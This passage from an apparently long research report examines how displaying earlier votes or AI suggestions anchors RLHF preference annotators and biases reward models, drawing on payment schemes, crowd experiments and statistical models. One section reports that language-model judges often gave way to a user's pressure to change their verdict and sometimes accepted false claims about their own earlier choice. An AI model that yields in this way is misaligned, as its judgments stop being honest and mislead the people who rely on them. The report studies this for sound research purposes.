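Bonuses for agreement make this incentive explicit. Suppose a developer pays 10 cents whenever an annotator's label matches that of a randomly chosen peer. An annotator sees that 80% of earlier annotators preferred poem B, reads both poems and prefers A. Liking A is some evidence that others will like it too, so the annotator raises their estimate of the share of peers who will choose A from 20% to 36%. Honestly choosing A would then earn 3.6 cents on average and choosing B 6.4 cents, so the annotator can earn more by reporting B while still preferring A.

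Without the display, the same bonus could encourage honesty. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, paying people for agreeing with peers on comparisons makes honesty the best strategy if their peers are also honest. This holds even for someone who needs a minimum score to be rehired. One condition is that, before judging, people have no reason to expect their peers to favor either item. An annotator who starts with a 50–50 expectation and then prefers A will think peers are more likely to choose A, so reporting A pays best. A display reading "80% preferred B" breaks that condition.

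*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment that uses related pairs. An annotator who prefers poem A to poem B should expect other people to prefer A to a third poem, C, and C to B. The annotator earns a bonus or pays a penalty depending on how their label compares with two peers' labels on those pairs. This method also assumes that people consider the items similar in advance, so a display could undermine it in the same way.

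Many companies check annotators' labels against an expert's rather than a peer's. Liu and colleagues describe this as the standard form of quality control, but it works poorly on close pairs. Suppose 60% of people, and the same share of experts, prefer poem A. A careful annotator would match a randomly chosen expert only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 50% for someone clicking at random. An annotator who always picked the majority's answer would match the expert 60% of the time. The score would rank someone who copied an accurate majority tag above someone who read the poems and answered honestly.

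Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, instead recommend basing bonuses on test pairs where it is very clear which response is better and the format looks ordinary. Honest annotators should do well on these, so they have less reason to guess what others think. But if the tags are usually right on easy pairs, someone who copies every tag will also pass.

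### Counting devices after a misleading hint

Faltings and colleagues tested how bonuses interact with a hint about earlier answers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photo of a crowd, where the correct count was 34. One group read that the average in earlier data was 60 devices per image, a second read that it was 34, and a third received no hint.

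The researchers also varied the pay, giving workers either a fixed 5 cents or 1 cent plus a possible bonus. The table shows the mean error, which is the distance between the workers' average count and 34.

| Bonus | No hint | Told 60 | Told 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| For a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Fixed bonus for matching a peer | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
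| Peer truth serum | Not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Without a bonus, the false hint raised the error from 1.07 to 5.63 (p = 0.027). The correct hint also raised it, to 2.94, but this increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The vague promise of a bonus for a "reasonable count" did not help, so telling annotators only that their employer will check quality may not help either.

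The fixed bonus for matching a peer did not make the false hint more harmful. The error was lower than without a bonus, although the difference was not statistically significant. A likely explanation is that paying for matches rewards effort as well as guessing the common answer, because workers who count carefully will arrive at similar numbers. Careful readers of two poems may still disagree, so the reward for effort would be weaker for preference labels.

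### The peer truth serum

The peer truth serum, the bonus that Faltings and colleagues designed, pays more for matching a peer on an unexpected answer:

bonus for matching a peer on answer a = c / R(a)

R(a) is the share of earlier answers that were a, and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus, which is paid only if there is a match.

For the poems, suppose R is the displayed vote share, 20% for A and 80% for B, and c is 2 cents. Matching a peer on A then pays 2/0.2 = 10 cents, and matching on B pays 2/0.8 = 2.5 cents. An annotator who prefers A expects 36% of peers to agree, and one who prefers B expects 84%.

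| Annotator's real preference | Label | Expected pay with a fixed 10-cent bonus | Expected pay with the serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| A | B | 6.4 cents | 1.6 cents |
| B | A | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| B | B | 8.4 cents | 2.1 cents |

Both annotators earn most by reporting B under the fixed bonus, but by answering honestly under the serum. The serum rewards the answer whose expected share has grown by the largest proportion, even if another answer is still more common. Liking A raises the expected share for A from 20% to 36%, while the expected share for B falls.

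In the counting experiment, the serum cut the error after the false hint by about 86%, from 5.63 to 0.80 (p = 0.009). The researchers used a simplified version of the serum that paid 1 cent for a match close to the supposed average and 6 cents for any other match, while the ordinary matching scheme paid a fixed 4 cents.

The result is promising but uncertain. The serum's advantage over the fixed matching bonus narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The researchers launched the versions in separate batches instead of randomly assigning workers, so each version may have drawn different kinds of people. When they repeated the false hint with a fixed payment of 1 cent, the error was 2.84, about half the original figure. Measured against this lower error, the serum's reduction would be 72%.

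Using the serum for preference labels would pose further problems. The developer has to know what annotators expect their peers to say. Annotators could also agree to report the rarer answer every time, which in the example would earn each of them 10 cents a label. The serum removes only the financial reason to follow the majority, so it would not stop an annotator from following it if the display had persuaded them.

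### When anticipating peers improves accuracy

An earlier experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen seems to support the opposite approach. They compared social and financial incentives for Mechanical Turk workers who classified a website's content. Workers were most accurate when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' answers and tied their pay to predicting those answers. Faltings and colleagues report that the researchers explained this by suggesting that workers judge more objectively when they consider how others would respond.

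The two findings are compatible. Faltings and colleagues point out that the possible answers in earlier experiments of this kind were about equally likely. Because no answer was an obvious guess, workers could best predict other people's answers by examining the website. A displayed verdict would let them guess without doing so.

The approach did not work well in the counting task either. Faltings and colleagues used Shaw, Horton and Chen's wording for the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks workers to predict how others will answer. It produced the largest error both for workers given no hint and for those given a hint of 60. In the truth serum versions, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% in the others, so confusion probably explains part of the failure.

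Accuracy also means something different for preferences than for facts, such as whether a website contains a certain kind of content. An annotator who prefers poem A has not made a mistake if most people prefer B. If that annotator reports the answer they expect from peers, the label may predict the majority's preference better but hide the annotator's own.

### Which developers screen annotators by agreement?

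Chalkidis found detailed information about how developers choose annotators mainly in reports from 2022 and 2023, and almost none in later ones. People outside the companies therefore can't tell how common agreement-based screening is today.

Annotators can face pressure to agree throughout a project. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study outside RLHF, 14 annotators labeled the sentiment of comments about an uprising in Bangladesh. To qualify, they needed a score of at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If an annotator's agreement later fell too low, the researchers paused that person's work and retrained them.

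*HPSv3* (2025) uses human preference labels to train a model that scores AI-generated images. Before starting, annotators had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. The developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. A display that artificially increased agreement could help doubtful pairs pass this filter.

The best-documented RLHF case is InstructGPT (2022), for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports a "soft" cutoff at 75% agreement. An entry test like this selects people who think like the researchers, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to follow their peers afterward. Continuing checks against hidden reference answers could give them one, if they assume that the majority verdict they are shown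 usually matches the hidden answer.

Other projects have avoided judging annotators by agreement. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they "did not filter workers based on agreement", as Chalkidis notes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a dataset meant to capture varied preferences, asked annotators for written reasons and removed more than 350 of them for failing attention or quality checks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) used a language model to flag vague explanations, and people reviewed the annotators who wrote them. Someone with an unusual preference can pass checks like these by explaining it well.

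### Participants with a flat fee are in between

The Prolific participants in the moral-dilemma experiment, like annotators, worked for money, judged stories they had not chosen and saw no arguments. But like forum users, they lost nothing by disagreeing with the majority. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and Chen and colleagues excluded only 12 of the 2,171 who finished, for failing attention checks.

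Vote shares still changed some of their verdicts, so anchoring does not require agreement-based pay. Annotators who earn more by matching others would have another reason to switch, but the experiment cannot show how much this would increase the effect.

Chatbot users who compare two responses to their own questions are another intermediate group. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preference labels from them instead of from contracted professionals, and checking their reliability with pairs in which one response comes from a model known to be better. These users have no pay at stake and know what they wanted from the answer, which should make them harder to sway than annotators. But they may also put less effort into the comparison, and a tag would then give them an easy way to avoid judging for themselves.

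## Do preference annotators see earlier labels, and has a shift been measured?

In the largest recent public preference datasets, several annotators label each pair of responses independently. Much less is public about what people see when they review a label, or how AI companies collect data for their own products. A narrow search found no published experiment that randomly showed some annotators a human consensus on pairs of AI responses while others labeled blind, though one may exist. In the closest studies, researchers showed people an AI's verdict or changed something else on the screen.

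### What annotators see in practice

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected preferences on 40,476 pairs of AI responses. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators. The project required three to five independent annotators for each pair, so they presumably could not see one another's labels. Each annotator chose one of six levels, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or indicated that neither response was valid, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators could search the web to check facts, but the rules banned language models, which could have given them a verdict.

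Other people's judgments can still reach annotators indirectly. Scale AI runs moderated discussion channels for its workers, similar to InstructGPT's shared chat room. Annotators could have discussed particular pairs there even if they labeled independently, though nothing suggests that they did.

Review exposes people to earlier labels more directly. Quality control for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series, included manual reviews of finished annotations. Reviewers usually have to see a label to check it, so they are unlikely to judge the pair blind. Wang and colleagues mention these reviews only briefly and don't say whether reviewers judged the pair themselves first or whether they could change the label.

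Some projects settle disagreements by asking another person to look at the conflicting labels and decide, a step called adjudication. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a rule instead. The developers score each label from −3 to 3, with no zero, then keep the three labels that agree most and average them. They discard the pair of responses if those three labels differ by more than 2 points.

Suppose five annotators give the goldfish poems −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favor poem B. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, meaning "B is better". According to NVIDIA's description of the dataset, the public version includes individual preferences from up to three annotators per pair. Anyone who downloaded it would probably see the three preferences for B but not the two for A.

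With five annotators, the rule can never discard a pair for disagreement, even if they choose levels at random, because at least three must favor the same response and labels on the same side differ by at most 2 points. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but they attribute it partly to this filtering. Agreement in the released data therefore can't show whether the annotators influenced one another.

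Outsiders know even less about most other projects. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Lambert also describes several labeling screens, including an early one from Anthropic and the public comparison site Arena, but doesn't mention any of them showing other people's votes. This is weak evidence that annotators normally give their first labels without seeing anyone else's. Lambert adds that the effects of small interface changes are "not well-studied".

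### When an AI suggests the label

Labeling software can show annotators a suggested answer before they choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of such suggestions using an open-source tool called Potato. Their 410 annotators read quotes from community conversations and marked the themes that applied. In the main experiment, the conversations were about COVID-19 in New York, and the 20 possible themes included mistrust of vaccines and help from employers.

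Five annotators labeled each of 200 quotes without suggestions. Other groups of five labeled the same quotes with suggestions from GPT-4, which appeared as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted boxes on the form. The researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the annotators also applied.

| Annotators who had to apply the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
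|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. At the usual threshold, three of five, the increase is more than 40 points, far larger than any effect in the experiments where people saw majority votes. But a majority vote magnifies changes in individual behavior. Suppose every annotator has the same independent chance of applying a suggested theme. If that chance rises by 25 points, from 45% to 70%, the share of themes with at least three supporters rises by about 43 points, from 41% to 84%. Real themes vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the individual effect.

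The suggestions changed the overall results as well as individual labels. A majority of annotators found that speakers based their decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions, and in 19 with the plain list. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, so asking them how sure they are would not reveal the problem. They didn't work faster, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have used up any time they saved.

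Annotators got about 12% of the built-in comprehension checks wrong, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. This is some evidence that they kept reading, but the checks used themes that almost everyone had recognized in an earlier test. If GPT-4 recognized them too, a careless annotator could have passed by copying a suggestion.

One reason to expect a smaller effect on preference labels is that an annotator comparing two poems already has both options in view, while a suggested theme can point out something the annotator overlooked in a long list. But the annotators who were given suggested themes saw them before forming their own answers, as would anyone who saw a tag above the poems before choosing. The suggestions also came from a single model. Annotators might give more weight to the verdicts of several colleagues, or less if they consider the model an expert.

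### Following a verdict that is wrong

It is easier to tell whether someone was wrong to follow a suggestion about a factual claim than one about a theme or poem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already classified each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers' AI fact-checker matched those classifications 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for paid participants working alone.

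The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that matched its most common verdict. A confidence of 80% therefore resembles an 80% vote share, except that all the answers came from one model.

Jain and colleagues were most interested in the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of unaided participants 71.3%, so deferring to the fact-checker would have made people less accurate.

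The researchers tested ten forms of assistance, each with different participants. Participants relied too much on the assistance when it included the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it included only search results and quoted evidence. The best overall results came from accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and giving the remaining sentences to people who could see the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help.

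As participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. We may therefore learn little from short experiments about annotators who label for months, even if those experiments measure the first day accurately.

As AI answers become harder for people to check alone, more annotators may see a model's opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, proposes showing human raters critiques written by a model. It also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

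### Reconsidering a choice between two responses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an older study, had people compare pairs of chatbot answers but lacked a suitable comparison for measuring a shift. The 58 participants, mostly graduate students, judged six language models' answers to 80 questions. Their labels were used to evaluate chatbots and AI judges, not to train a reward model. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

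Even the 34% is a raw rate, with nothing subtracted for people who would have reconsidered anyway, so it doesn't measure how many choices GPT-4's judgment would have changed. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of choices changed without any verdict, although the three-day delay makes that test a poor control.

The researchers also showed GPT-4's judgment only to people who had disagreed with it. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (81%). Someone who disagreed with GPT-4 was therefore often in the minority among people too, so regression to the mean could explain some of the changes.

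When people see a verdict only after disagreeing with it, any change they make will usually increase agreement. Suppose people and GPT-4 disagree on 15 of 100 pairs, and people switch on 34% of those. Agreement would rise from 85% to about 90%, but the higher figure would no longer measure agreement between two independent judges. A company would create the same problem if it asked annotators to reconsider only when they contradicted its reward model.

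The gap between the two answers shows that in at least 41% of cases, people called GPT-4's judgment reasonable but would not change their own. Someone can see why others like the joke about a goldfish's memory and still prefer the neater rhymes. Accepting another view as reasonable is therefore a poor measure of anchoring.

### How firmly do annotators hold their choices?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if someone replaced their choice. Fifty participants on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response by itself and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

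Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. The other 11 each caught at least one swap but missed 26 of their 44 swaps in total. In one trial, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response for its accuracy, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

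The participants' written explanations complicate the 91% figure. Wu had language models classify each one by the response it seemed to describe, then checked the results.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% |
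| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong response. More than a third fit the original choice, so some of the people who wrote them may have remembered that choice without noticing the swap, or explained it without reading the page carefully. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

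The experiment shows that people can fail to notice when the response they just chose is swapped for the other one. It does not show that people defer to others' opinions, because participants never saw any. It also doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labeling platform would already have recorded the label. Participants saw only one response on the explanation page, while many professional platforms keep both in view, which would make a swap easier to notice.

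Poor memory of the first choice could still make anchoring easier, because an annotator who doesn't remember choosing poem A won't try to stay consistent with that choice. If a screen wrongly showed B as the annotator's first choice, that might shift the second answer without any mention of a majority. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so this is a guess.

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of weak preferences in ratings people gave without any swap or display. In PRISM, they looked for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 comparisons, or 20%. One person gave 87 and 54 to an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

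In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, the equivalent figure was 36% of 673 comparisons. This overstates the inconsistency, because most of those comparisons were between requests that differed in meaning, so one deserved a higher score. Among requests that meant the same thing, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, so they may not be typical.

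A person's ratings can change while their preferences stay the same. Someone might give poem A 80 points and poem B 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday. Both ratings fell by 20 points, but the person still prefers A. To find out how often choices change, researchers would have to ask people to compare the same pairs again.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that the exchange gave people no real basis for an opinion in 25 of these cases. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a preference from whatever considerations came to mind, and a displayed verdict could affect what comes to mind.

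### Numbers on the screen, training and wording

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran the closest randomized test of adding information to a preference-labeling screen. Participants watched a vehicle take two different paths across a grid and chose the better path, rather than comparing AI responses. They had already learned the scoring rules: each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

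The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 40 people. One group saw how many points the vehicle earned on each path. Another saw how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones, a quantity called regret. A control group saw only the paths. The two measures can favor different paths, since a vehicle might pick up a coin now but end up farther from its destination. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them made choices that followed the displayed measure more closely than the control group's did (p < 0.01).

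It made sense for participants to use these numbers, because the numbers were correct and participants knew the vehicle was supposed to score points. The experiment shows that people will use relevant numbers without being told to, but it doesn't show that they would follow a misleading one. The closest equivalent in RLHF would be a reward model's score beside each poem, which annotators might treat as a measure of quality, rightly or wrongly. A vote share would give them a different kind of information.

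Training and question wording also changed the labels. In one experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate either points or regret before labeling, and both lessons moved choices in the intended direction. In another, some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and their choices moved slightly toward the path that earned more points (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how closely choices followed regret.

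Each group in these two experiments had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual labels, although each person supplied dozens of them and labels from the same person tend to be similar. The p-values therefore probably overstate how certain the results are.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual pairs, gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. If training is the explanation, it could shift many annotators' labels in the same direction even when each annotator labels blind. Comparing one contractor's tagged labels with another's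 blind labels would then mix the effect of the tag with the effect of training.

### Would AI judges resist pressure?

Developers can replace some annotators with language models, but these can be swayed too. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two responses and explain their choice, then sent each a follow-up message calmly stating that it had chosen the other response. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

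Explicit pressure worked far better. In another version, the message correctly described the model's choice but said that the user thought the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false claim about their choice.

The pressure came from one user's opinion and a direct request to reconsider, so we can't infer from the result how models would respond to a vote share. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But developers can avoid the problem more easily with AI judges than with people, because they can start a new conversation for every pair, containing only the prompt and the two responses.

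## What do anchored labels do to a reward model?

The Bradley-Terry formula attributes every label to the gap between two reward scores. If a display pushes annotators toward poem A, the reward model learns to score A higher than their own preferences justify. Adding the display's effect to the formula gives a rough idea of how large that error could be.

### A formula that includes the display

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δr + λ(m − ½))

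Δr is the reward gap that blind labels would produce, m is the share of displayed votes that went to A, and λ (lambda) is the strength of anchoring. An evenly split vote has no effect because m − ½ is then zero. The formula is only an illustration, and the value of λ below is assumed rather than estimated from annotators.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer poem A when they label blind, so Δr is 0.405, and let λ be 2. On a pair that divides blind annotators evenly, a 4-to-1 vote would move about 15 labels in 100. That is within the 2-to-22-point range found in the experiments with paid participants, although those experiments measured how often people changed an answer rather than how they first answered.

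A developer collects five blind labels and shows the result to everyone who labels the pair afterward. The last column gives the gap a reward model would learn if it exactly fitted the later labels for this pair.

| Blind votes (A–B) | How often this happens | Later labels for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 8% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4–1 | 26% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 3–2 | 35% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2–3 | 23% | 55% | 0.2 |
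| 1–4 | 8% | 45% | −0.2 |
| 0–5 | 1% | 36% | −0.6 |

When labelers see an earlier 4-to-1 vote for A, the fitted reward gap between A and B is about two and a half times the gap from blind labels. When they see a 4-to-1 vote for B instead, the reward model scores B higher, even though most people prefer A.

### Exaggeration on average, reversal by chance

Most people prefer A, so the first five labels usually favor it, and displaying them usually pushes later annotators toward A too. Averaged over all the possible early votes, 64% of later labels go to A instead of 60%. The reward model therefore learns a reward gap of 0.58 instead of 0.41, which overstates a mild preference.

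But five labels are a small sample, and B wins the blind vote 32% of the time. In this example, a 3-to-2 win for B is too weak to reverse the later labels, but a 4-to-1 or 5-to-0 win does reverse them, and that happens 9% of the time. A tag reading "Consensus: B" could do more harm than showing the vote share because it hides the margin. If annotators reacted to the tag as they would to a 4-to-1 vote, the later labels would reverse every time B won the blind vote, or 32% of the time.

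A display can change the gap by at most λ/2, which is 1 here, so only close pairs can be reversed. A pair with blind support above 73% keeps its order whatever the first five annotators chose. If λ were 1, only a unanimous vote for B would reverse the order of the poems.

A real reward model learns which features, such as length or tone, predict the labels across thousands of pairs, rather than fitting each pair separately. If the reversals are unrelated to those features, they should partly cancel out, but the exaggeration would remain. But early annotators may share a habit, such as skimming and choosing the longer response. Displaying their verdicts would then bias the labels of careful annotators in the same direction, and the reward model could learn that bias.

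### When new labels feed the display

So far the display has stayed fixed after five blind labels. If the software updates it after every label, each influenced choice adds to the count that influences the next annotator. This can cause an information cascade, in which annotators follow earlier choices and later annotators mistake those choices for independent support.

Suppose five annotators label the poems in turn, and each sees how all the earlier ones voted. With the same 60% blind preference and λ at 2, the formula gives these results:

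| Five labels per pair | All blind | Each sees the earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 60% | 63% |
| Chance that two of the labels agree | 52% | 66% |
| Unanimous votes | 9% | 32% |
| Unanimous votes for B | 1% | 7% |
| Majorities for A | 68% | 67% |

Agreement rises sharply, but the majority picks the more popular poem slightly less often. The example probably overstates the first annotator's influence, because the formula gives a single vote as much weight as a 5-to-0 result, and real annotators might discount a single vote.

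Individual labels can improve while majorities get worse. Yang and Grenier explain this in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, using three groups of three people. Without influence, two people in each group answer correctly, so all three majorities are right. With influence, two groups become unanimously correct, which doesn't change their majorities. In the third group, the mistaken person answers first and wins over one of the others, so the majority becomes wrong. Correct answers rise from six to seven out of nine, while correct majorities fall from three to two.

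Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found the same pattern in a laboratory. Participants stated in turn which of two answers they thought was correct. When they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, their individual votes became more accurate, but majorities were wrong more often. The *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* counts correct majorities on 25 of the easier questions. In one session, the majority was correct on 24 questions when participants voted independently and on 17 when they could see earlier votes. Influenced groups had fewer correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie.

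The researchers then ran a larger experiment online, with up to 100 people answering each question. Groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. An early mistaken majority on difficult questions survived all 100 answers, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute. These questions had factual answers, whereas the "right" majority for two poems is only the one that blind labels would produce. Close pairs are still similar to difficult questions, because people's own judgment gives them little reason to disagree with the earlier votes.

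### Would more labels correct an early mistake?

With λ at 2, more labels would eventually correct the mistake, but slowly. If the first five votes go 4 to 1 for B, it takes about 28 more labels on average for the running total to return to an even split, compared with 15 from blind annotators. Datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference have three to five labels per pair, so collection would stop long before then.

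With much stronger anchoring, the mistake can become permanent. In the formula, once λ exceeds 4, an evenly liked pair has two possible long-run outcomes, one with a majority for each response. For the poems, the threshold is about 6. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) derives a threshold of this kind in an economic model of people who care about one another's choices. At a λ of 6, a 4-to-1 vote would move an evenly divided pair to 86%, a much larger effect than the experiments with paid participants found.

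Yang and Grenier looked for signs of two outcomes in data from four earlier experiments on factual questions. In the three where people answered in turn, the results of influenced groups fitted two clusters better than one, while those of independent groups formed a single cluster. In the fourth, people answered independently and then revised their answers, and one cluster fitted both conditions better than two. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the small number of revisions.

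A majority tag can lock in a mistake more easily than a vote share, because a narrow lead gets the same tag as a large one. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) tested such a label on Mechanical Turk. Workers chose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. For 587 of them, the researchers put a randomly chosen answer first and called it the most popular. These workers picked the first answer 59% of the time, compared with 52% in a control group that saw no label.

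Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model to these choices and used it to simulate a website that always puts the leading answer first. In the model, a share p of people pick the first answer regardless of its quality. Some others choose at random, and the rest pick whichever answer is closer to their own guess. The better answer is certain to end up on top only if the share who would favor it on quality alone exceeds

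1 / (2(1 − p))

With p at 0.2, close to the estimated value, the threshold is 62.5%. The poems, at 60%, fall just short. Below the threshold, an early lead for the worse answer could last, and in the simulations it often lasted through 20,000 votes. When the difference in quality was large, the better answer won. However, the simulated website also put the popular answer in the top position, so the results combine the effects of popularity and position. Annotation software that shuffles the positions would remove the position effect.

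### How many independent labels remain?

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated labels into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of labels on a pair and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between them. Every label counts in full if ρ is 0, while at 1 the labels are all copies and count as one. In the example where five annotators see the earlier votes, ρ is nearly 0.3. At 0.3, five labels count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent labels.

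Buying more labels hardly helps. When ρ is 0.3, ten labels count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 3.3. The limit is 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many labels are bought. For a pair with 60% support, a ρ of 0.3 doubles the typical error of a ten-label vote share, from 15 percentage points to 30.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. None of the models saw another's answer, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When they instead chose between two AI responses, they were equivalent to 2.0. Statistical methods for weighting the judges recovered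 at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another.

People did better, but their labels were correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so showing annotators earlier verdicts would add to a correlation that already exists. These figures come from questions with a reference answer, and labels from annotators comparing poems could be more or less correlated.

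The effective number also depends on what the labels are for. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as about two votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The same models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels for estimating how people's answers were divided. The second measure is closer to what matters for training a reward model, because the reward gap depends on the vote share, not only on the winner.

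### Why agreement is a poor check

Anchoring makes annotators agree more often whether or not the verdict they see is right, and developers often treat agreement as a sign of good labels. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs with unanimous votes. In the five-label example, this filter keeps more pairs if annotators see the earlier votes than if they are blind, but 22% of the unanimous votes wrongly go to the less popular poem, compared with 12% for blind annotators.

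When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, therefore allows that judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, and it keeps considering both explanations as new judgments arrive.

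*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a language model as a judge on 219 items, with and without a wrong earlier label. When the wrong label was present, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of answers matching that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The researchers also changed the format of the accompanying information, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

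### A shared push survives averaging

A bias that labelers share is a worse problem than low precision because averaging cannot remove it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, if a fraction f of labels come from people under the same influence, and that influence changes their preference by δ on average, the overall preference shifts by f × δ.

If 20% of annotators see a display that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose B, the overall share for B rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. Correlation between annotators makes this shift harder to detect but doesn't change its size. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

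For an evenly divided pair, a shift of 3 points changes the fitted reward gap by 0.12. That sounds negligible, but training can enlarge it. Under the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of the language model producing B instead of A are multiplied by

e^(shift in the reward gap / β)

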